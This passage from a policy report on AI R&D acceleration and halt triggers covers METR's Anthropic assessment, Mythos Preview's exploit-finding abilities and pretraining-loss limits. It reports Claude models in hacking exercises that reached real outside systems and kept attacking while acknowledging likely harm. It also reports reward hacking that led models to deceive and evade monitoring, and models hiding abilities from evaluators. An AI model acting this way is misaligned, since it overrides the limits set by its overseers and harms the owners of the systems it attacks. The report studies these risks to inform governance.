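The most thorough attempt to measure research automation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They also held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, and Anthropic could redact anything confidential.

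Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The index supported this conclusion, but its result depended on how METR analyzed it.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
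| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger.

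In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a sudden jump with the Mythos models followed by progress at about 1.63 times the old rate. METR's data do rule out a jump without faster progress afterward. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have believed in such a jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models made this view untenable. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, also criticized Anthropic's biological threshold.

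METR then tried to explain why progress had sped up. Its researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. They thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees said their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

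METR could not determine whether the speed-up extends to work that cannot be graded automatically, such as choosing which experiment to run. It did not try the unreleased models itself. Outsiders cannot check most of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

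METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

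### OpenAI's task counts and Google's steady line

OpenAI has published more about what its agents do than about how fast its models improve. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labor in its research organization. People still set the priorities, and very little of the agents' output went to high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

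OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

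These figures describe the tasks researchers chose to delegate, probably those they expected agents to manage. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate could stay level while automation advances. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind such measures, because the tasks agents cannot do become the new bottlenecks. Researchers had also run more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had grown too.

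Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI might still have contributed by making up for ideas becoming harder to find, a case Anthropic excluded from its threshold in July.

### Whether the threshold has been met

Anthropic's statements about whether it had met its threshold changed within days. Early in November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, the day after METR's assessment appeared, Cotra wrote that by her reading Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but said it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that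 both statements can be true, because the second is based on Anthropic's rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

A developer has declared that it crossed a threshold for a named hazard, which no company has done as clearly for AGI. There is still no consensus on the declaration, a problem that also affected the Turing test and ARC-AGI. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, three leading developers measure different things, and Anthropic can report in the same week that it has crossed the threshold and that its best released model has not.

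People who favor this trigger can answer that the disagreement about it is narrower than the one about AGI, where people dispute what would count as evidence. METR and Anthropic share a definition and a graph and disagree about how to read them. Google DeepMind could also see no speed-up in its own research while Anthropic's doubled in pace, and both companies would be right.

Secrecy may explain much of the uncertainty. An inspector with full access would know far more than the public does, and OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to publish their progress toward self-improving AI. Access helped METR rule out compute growth as the cause and find that Anthropic had understated its speed. But METR and Anthropic researchers saw the redacted material and were still significantly uncertain about what it meant. Inspectors from rival governments would probably disagree more.

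A more persuasive answer is that an early-warning marker should trigger while the danger is still small and the evidence still mixed. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson, who is more cautious, takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate its own research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow, because chips could still become a bottleneck. States that waited to find out who was right might have no time left to halt. Halting in November 2026, however, would have stopped very valuable work based on an estimate that could be as low as 1.1.

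They would also have to decide what to stop. A clause about individual models would not have applied to Mythos 5.2, but one about a company's rate of progress would have applied to Anthropic on November 10. Halting a single model might achieve little. In August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power OpenAI allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but researchers moved other models onto the free chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

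## Dangers that arrive by an unlisted route

Anthropic wrote thresholds for biological weapons and research automation because it expected danger from them. In April 2026 it announced a model that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public because of its hacking ability, for which Anthropic's policy had no threshold. Critics of narrow triggers had predicted something like this. How strongly the case supports them depends on whether anyone had foreseen the hazard and on what a general trigger would have done instead.

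### What Mythos Preview could do

Attackers can use software flaws, called vulnerabilities, to crash a computer or take control of it. An exploit is a program that does this, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. Few people have the skill to find zero-days and write exploits for them.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its new model. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked on different files at once, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

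The model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model found it in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model | Claude Mythos Preview |
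|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Taking full control of a fully patched program, from about 7,000 starting points | None | 10 |

Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that an attacker would also have to defeat. But the model built complete attacks in other tests, including one that chained four vulnerabilities to escape a browser's defenses. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to combine steps into a whole attack concerned them most. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

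Outsiders largely agreed about the ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and called the model a step up over earlier ones. In those tests, the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compared results on about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development. These conclusions didn't require a definition of intelligence, because testers can check whether an exploit works.

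### Where the ability came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a program to use the model for defense, also attributes the abilities to the model's skill at coding and reasoning.

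Only Anthropic can check this account, and the word "explicitly" leaves room for indirect training, since teaching a model to write and debug software is close to teaching it to find flaws. If the account is right, though, a company can't remove hacking ability the way it might remove biology papers from the training data, because that would mean giving up much of what customers pay for.

The ability also arrived quickly. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. New abilities tend to appear as models get better at predicting text, but developers can't reliably say which ones will come next. A trigger set a little above Opus 4.6's level would have fired only when testers examined the next model, after Anthropic had trained it.

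### A hazard that Anthropic had considered

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had already put "Cyber Operations" on a watch list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and gave the discovery of "novel zero-day exploit chains" as an example. The company set no threshold because it didn't know where one should lie. It also thought one might be unnecessary because the same abilities help defenders.

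The rewritten policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day that Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force when the company announced the model, has four thresholds. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research, but not hacking. In the system card, the report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that its policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

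Critics thought leaving hacking out of the new policy was a mistake. *Claude Mythos*, a LessWrong post about the system card, calls it "kind of wild", on the grounds that Anthropic already knew about the model when it issued the policy. The post also raises the possibility that Anthropic left hacking out deliberately, having decided to address it through the defensive program. The system card mentions early signs of strong general ability during training but gives no date for the discovery of the hacking skill, so it doesn't settle what the company knew in February.

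Anthropic's August risk report still had no chapter or rating for hacking, although hacking drove more of the changes in the report than any other subject, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). thezvi finds the exclusion odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. Anthropic's policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. But a treaty that copied the policy would also have omitted an ability whose effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", according to Anthropic.

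Other people's lists did cover hacking. Two of Karnofsky's six tripwires from 2024 concern cyber operations and software flaws, and OpenAI's framework has cybersecurity thresholds. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that one list can omit a hazard many people expect, but much weaker evidence for the more worrying claim that AI will become dangerous in ways nobody has thought of.

### What Anthropic did without a threshold

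Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They could use it only for security work. OpenAI was also preparing a model for release only to a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members.

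None of this stopped training. Mythos 5 followed in June, with cyber scores that Anthropic describes as only modestly above those of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI, by contrast, released Astra even though it had crossed the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. For developers acting voluntarily, whether a hazard was on the list mattered less than how much they wanted to avoid the harm and what they thought safeguards could do.

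A treaty would probably leave less room for discretion. Inspectors who found an unlisted danger would need a legal basis to act, and a government that wanted to continue could point out that its developer had broken no rule. The omission did little harm in April because Anthropic chose to be careful, and states can't count on developers making that choice.

General signals gave some warning. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities, and for the first time it held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before letting staff use it widely. Its capability index later showed general ability rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the earlier period from the later one. A rule to halt when the pace doubled would have applied under some of these choices but not others. No one could have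 learned from the index that hacking was the problem.

Anthropic's policy contains a weaker trigger based on general capability. When the company publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company published late. Nobody disputed that Mythos was significantly more capable. The dispute is partly about whether sharing a model with partners counts as public deployment, since Anthropic's announcement says that many partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks.

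### Mathematics and codes

None of the thresholds described so far mentions mathematics, although mathematical discoveries can threaten computer security. Banks, browsers and governments use encryption that relies on certain problems being hard to solve. RSA, a widely used system, would fail if someone found a fast way to split a very large number into its two prime factors. Nobody has proved that no such method exists.

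Of the mathematical results that AI helped produce in 2026, people most readily connect the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with encryption, because the hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof breaks no cipher, since an attack that relied on the hypothesis would have worked just as well before anyone proved it. The result matters for security because a system that helps settle a problem open since 1859 might also help find a fast method for solving one of the problems that encryption depends on.

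Mathematicians have caused this kind of damage without AI. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme that the US standards agency was considering as protection against future quantum computers. Their attack recovered a key in about an hour on a single ordinary processor core. It relied on a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, long before anyone proposed SIKE, so a reviewer looking for hazards in Kani's paper at the time would have found none.

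A list of hazards might cover a similar discovery by AI, depending on how the list is worded. Karnofsky's cyber tripwires concern hacking operations and flaws in software, but a broken mathematical assumption is not a flaw in any particular program. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security, which arguably includes cryptography. But the policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI, and under it the company will for now test only AI research, so nobody is required to look for a discovery in cryptography.

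Drafters could easily add codebreaking to the list, and could define it more precisely than most hazards. Cryptographers publish estimates of how many operations the best known attack on each standard cipher would need. A clause could take effect when a model finds an attack that reduces one of these figures by a stated factor, which avoids vague words like "significant". Evaluators could test models on deliberately weakened ciphers, as cryptographers already do with attacks devised by people.

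Even a precise clause might not prevent the harm. Once someone knows how to break a cipher, stopping the model's training doesn't erase that knowledge. The world would have to replace the cipher, which can take years, and a halt would help only if it prevented further discoveries in the meantime. There would also be a case for letting the model continue if people were using it to find weaknesses before an enemy did.

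### Agents that acted without a malicious user

Biological thresholds measure how much a model helps a person who wants to cause harm. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that in mid-2026, Claude models working on hacking exercises reached real systems outside the exercises and acted against them, although nobody intended any harm.

In one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the environment contained clear evidence that the internet was real, and that the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. Researchers then edited the record to make this evidence clearer and reran the model from that point. It still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged in its reasoning that real harm was more likely. Anthropic called the behavior misaligned but narrow, because the models never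 stopped trying to solve the exercises.

A trigger based on malicious users would not have fired, since the people who set the exercises only wanted to test the models. A trigger based on hacking ability might have fired, because a test of that skill gives the same result whoever is asking. Drafters can therefore cover more cases by describing what a system can do without specifying who might ask for it.

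Ability was only part of the cause of these incidents. The models also had a route to outside systems and a tendency to keep attacking in pursuit of an assigned goal. After the April announcement, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* had urged policymakers to ask what a capable model will do when it has a hard goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints. Neither a list of harmful skills nor a measure of general intelligence answers that question. A very capable model without internet access could not have caused these incidents, while a weaker one with access might have.

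Anthropic's framework does include dangers from a model's own actions. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies to systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy to make sabotage plausible. The company had already judged that Mythos Preview and some earlier models met it. But the threshold is meant to address sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, which is far worse than these incidents. It mainly requires the company to report on its models and monitoring. A conditional halt with the same threshold would have begun before the incidents and stopped several models that caused no serious damage.

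As in biology, deliberate misuse in other areas mostly involved weaker models. Only one of the operations that Anthropic disrupted across seven areas, including hacking and fraud, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The restrictions may have worked, or criminals may not have needed the stronger models.

### The assumptions behind a passed test

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained the underlying problem in *Declare and Justify* (2024), before any of these cases. A test can show that a model is dangerous, because evaluators see it do something dangerous. A model that passes every test is safe only if several assumptions also hold:

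- **Threats.** The evaluators have thought of every way that the model could cause serious harm.
- **Proxies.** A model that fails the test tasks could not manage the dangerous tasks they stand for.
- **Elicitation.** The evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do, with good prompts and tools.

To make predictions about models that haven't been trained yet, evaluators need further assumptions about which abilities would come first and how quickly others would follow. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. They would have regulators require developers to state and defend each one. Development would halt if a test showed unacceptable danger or if the defense was inadequate.

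Barnett and Thiergart's rule would stop training unless the developer shows that the list and the tests are good enough, whereas an ordinary dangerous-capability trigger lets training continue unless somebody shows that the model has the ability. Applied strictly, the rule would probably have halted frontier development in 2024, given their view of the evidence. States would also have to agree on what counts as an adequate defense, which might be as hard as agreeing on what counts as general intelligence.

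Developers concede much of this diagnosis. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified tests in 2024, it said they "may miss emerging risks", though it also said they might be too cautious. The Mythos Preview system card reports mistakes, found late, that could have led Anthropic to underestimate the model's capabilities, and the company was not confident it had found them all. The way companies draw up their lists also favors known dangers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies identify threats partly by studying past attacks, such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and NotPetya in 2017.

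### Three answers to the objection

Drafters can extend a list to cover a missing danger, but they may not do so. Experts had named hacking long before Mythos Preview, and cryptography would fit in a short clause. Yet Anthropic had hacking on its watch list in May 2025, withheld a model because of it in April 2026, and issued further versions of its policy in May and July without adding a threshold for it. A treaty would be harder to amend than a company's policy, and a state that led in the unlisted ability would have a reason to block the change.

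Another answer is that most listed hazards grow with general ability, so a trigger for one will often catch a system that is dangerous in another way. Mythos Preview partly supports this, because the improvements that made it better at hacking also made it better at research and biology. But Anthropic judged that it had crossed neither the threshold for novel weapons nor the one for automated research. Doubt about whether models had crossed the threshold for known weapons dated back to Opus 4, so a halt triggered by doubt would have begun eleven months earlier, for an unrelated reason. Neither that halt nor one triggered by a confirmed crossing would have been a response to the jump in hacking ability.

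Frameworks can also include an open-ended category. Five days before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in cases its policy doesn't otherwise cover. For regulatory purposes, it also defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. Hacking could fall under that definition without being named. Such clauses cover unlisted dangers in principle, but someone still has to notice the danger and persuade others that it qualifies. Rival states might argue about "large-scale harm" for as long as they would about AGI. Some draft laws combine narrow and general triggers to avoid relying on a single clause.

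### An invented example

How much a general trigger would add can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose that a list of hazards covers 70% of the routes by which a system might become dangerous, weighted by how likely each is. Tests detect 80% of the dangers on the list before harm occurs. The list then fires in time in

0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, or 56% of cases.

Of the remaining 44%, 30 points are dangers that nobody listed and 14 are listed dangers that the tests missed. Now add a general trigger that fires in time half the time. If its successes and failures are independent of the list's, it catches half of the 44%:

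0.56 + 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.78, or 78%.

Drafters who only lengthened the list would have to cover 97.5% of routes to do as well, because the tests would still miss a fifth of what was on it.

It is generous to assume that the two triggers are independent, because both may depend on the same evaluators and tests. If a model hides its abilities or evaluators use poor prompts, its scores will be too low on both the hazard tests and the general index. The general trigger would then fire mostly in cases the list had already caught. The combined figure depends on how often the general trigger fires in the cases the list misses. In each row below, the general trigger still works half the time overall.

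| General trigger fires when the list misses | General trigger fires when the list also fires | At least one fires in time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30% | 89% |
| 50% (independent) | 50% | 78% |
| 25% | 70% | 67% |
| 10% | 81% | 60% |
| 0% | 89% | 56% |

The top row is possible if the general trigger is especially good at detecting unlisted dangers, as its supporters hope. Its catch rate may differ between the two kinds of miss. It might catch half of the unlisted dangers but only a tenth of the listed ones that got past the tests, since the same faulty testing would affect both triggers. The combined figure would then be 0.56 + 0.15 + 0.014, or about 72%.

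A second trigger also produces more false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 frontier training runs would produce a dangerous system. The list fires wrongly on 5% of the 95 safe runs, and the general trigger on 20%, because a broadly capable system is not necessarily dangerous. If the triggers are independent, the results are as follows.

| | List alone | List and general trigger |
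|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs stopped in time, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Safe runs stopped, out of 95 | about 5 | about 23 |

The general trigger stops one more dangerous run and about 18 more safe ones, or roughly 16 needless halts for each extra danger caught. If it fires in only 10% of the cases that the list misses, the ratio rises to about 80 needless halts per extra danger caught. People who expect a missed danger to end in extinction would accept either ratio, but those who expect something like a wave of cyberattacks, from which societies recover, might reject both.

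A needless halt might do harm. If states had stopped the training of Mythos Preview, the partners would not have used it to find those 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers might have found some of them first. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, though they warn of a difficult transition. Frequent false alarms would also weaken the agreement. Governments that had halted about a quarter of their safe projects would be tempted to withdraw, and if they did, the list would no longer protect anyone.

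False alarms are less disruptive if a general trigger leads to closer inspection before it leads to a halt. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, called for full testing whenever a model was "notably more capable", which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in how people used the model. A false alarm then leads to some weeks of testing, so evaluators can set the trigger low. The inspection catches an unlisted danger only if the inspectors look beyond the list, as Anthropic's did when they tested Mythos Preview for hacking even though no threshold depended on the result.

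## Pretraining loss as a limit on general capability

A halt triggered by general intelligence requires a way to measure it, and the tests that machines kept passing gave drafters little help. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, which has no passing score. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and it falls as models improve. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The leading companies would agree on a limit and commit not to go below it until people can monitor AI better.

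### How to calculate it

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for the other tokens. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

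loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens predicted, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative logarithms are about 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is about 1.54 and the perplexity is about 4.6. A perplexity of 4.6 means the same average uncertainty as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens.

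Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits anyone with the model needs to store it. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10, so the model with the lower loss would make the same file about 23% smaller. To compress a proof or a computer program that well, a model has to learn some of the regularities that make the next line predictable. Pachocki therefore regards pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence and later techniques as ways of harnessing it.

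### Pachocki's figures

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. The figures it has published start with GPT-3.5 and were measured on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, lists the abilities that Pachocki connects with each level.

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
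|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving mathematical problems that had long been open |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached when the essay appeared) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki does not name |

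In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, successors to a model with a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window within about five to six months, compared with around three years at the older rate.

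gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that history. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement, and Mowshowitz, who doubts it, notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. If gw is right, the backlog will run out and the curve should flatten. A state that planned its inspections around a three-year wait in late 2025 would still have been badly wrong.

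### The limit and the condition for lifting it

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the paragraph containing Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki thinks a measure based on perplexity could give developers "a shared benchmark for general intelligence", however much of the work AI does. He wants an industry standard that specifies a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and a concrete milestone that developers must reach before crossing it. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects the main current auditing methods to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

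The essay gives 0.68 to 0.70 as the range where he expects new abilities, but does not say the limit should be set there. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them. This in effect answers the objection about unlisted routes, since a limit on loss would apply even if no one had named the danger.

Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Companies measure loss on different texts, and loss does not translate directly into success at real tasks. Letting a model reason step by step makes it much more capable without reducing its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because even a perfect model could not predict some of what people write. Near that minimum, a tiny fall in loss could bring a large gain in ability.

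This last concession makes it hard to choose a limit, because drafters would not know where the floor is. If the floor were 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the loss above the floor. If the floor were 0.40, the same fall would remove only 19%.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with an essay on November 30. The Next Web reported that they want companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They gave no value for any limit. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what they called "a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, although Altman and Pachocki's *Built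 for broad benefit* (2026) had called in June for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when needed.

### Similar loss, different abilities

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 and published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

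First, pretraining loss does not measure the effect of the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Kaplan illustrates this with models that have almost the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's capability index. The Japanese news site oaoage tabulates his figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

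| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal to one another | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. This is a serious defect in a limit meant to track general ability.

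Kaplan also objects that developers could easily evade the limit. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a change in training methods could worsen a model's pretraining loss without making the model weaker.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained for high scores can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic graders, and Kaplan says there is evidence that defective ones contributed to recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) connects his warning to Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people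 and evade monitoring.

Pachocki's proposal combines loss with "other measurements" but does not name them. Kaplan lists three to track alongside loss: overall ability after all training, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators inside the companies, and thinks the measures could support chief executive Dario Amodei's plan to delay using a new model to help build the next one.

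Kaplan and Pachocki both have a commercial interest in the outcome. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published loss curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors. A limit on loss might therefore soon have constrained Anthropic. Kaplan's index scores are still hard to dismiss, and they agree with Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from stages after pretraining.

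### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap on pretraining loss would miss. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version, before any later training, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from that loss and its release date. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

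With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. Scores for the best open models as a group rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the usual progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in pretraining. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Ivanov doubts that the 52% figure necessarily carries over to a real cap. Companies would move money and researchers into the stages that remained free, so those stages would probably improve faster than they did when pretraining was also open. The figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Halving the pace would still give safety researchers time, but a treaty that promised a halt would mislead the people relying on it if it only slowed progress.

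### How to build a capability index

Kaplan's case against loss relies on the capability index that Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI, which based its original on a paper by Ho and colleagues. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's version, explains that the method comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics for scoring exams in which people answer different questions.

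The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and places both on one scale. In a standard form of the equation,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results.

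Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and a is 1 for both. A model with ability 2 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If another model scores 95% on the easy benchmark, the equation gives it an ability of about 3.9 and predicts 72% on the hard one, even if nobody has run that test. The index can therefore compare models that have taken different tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

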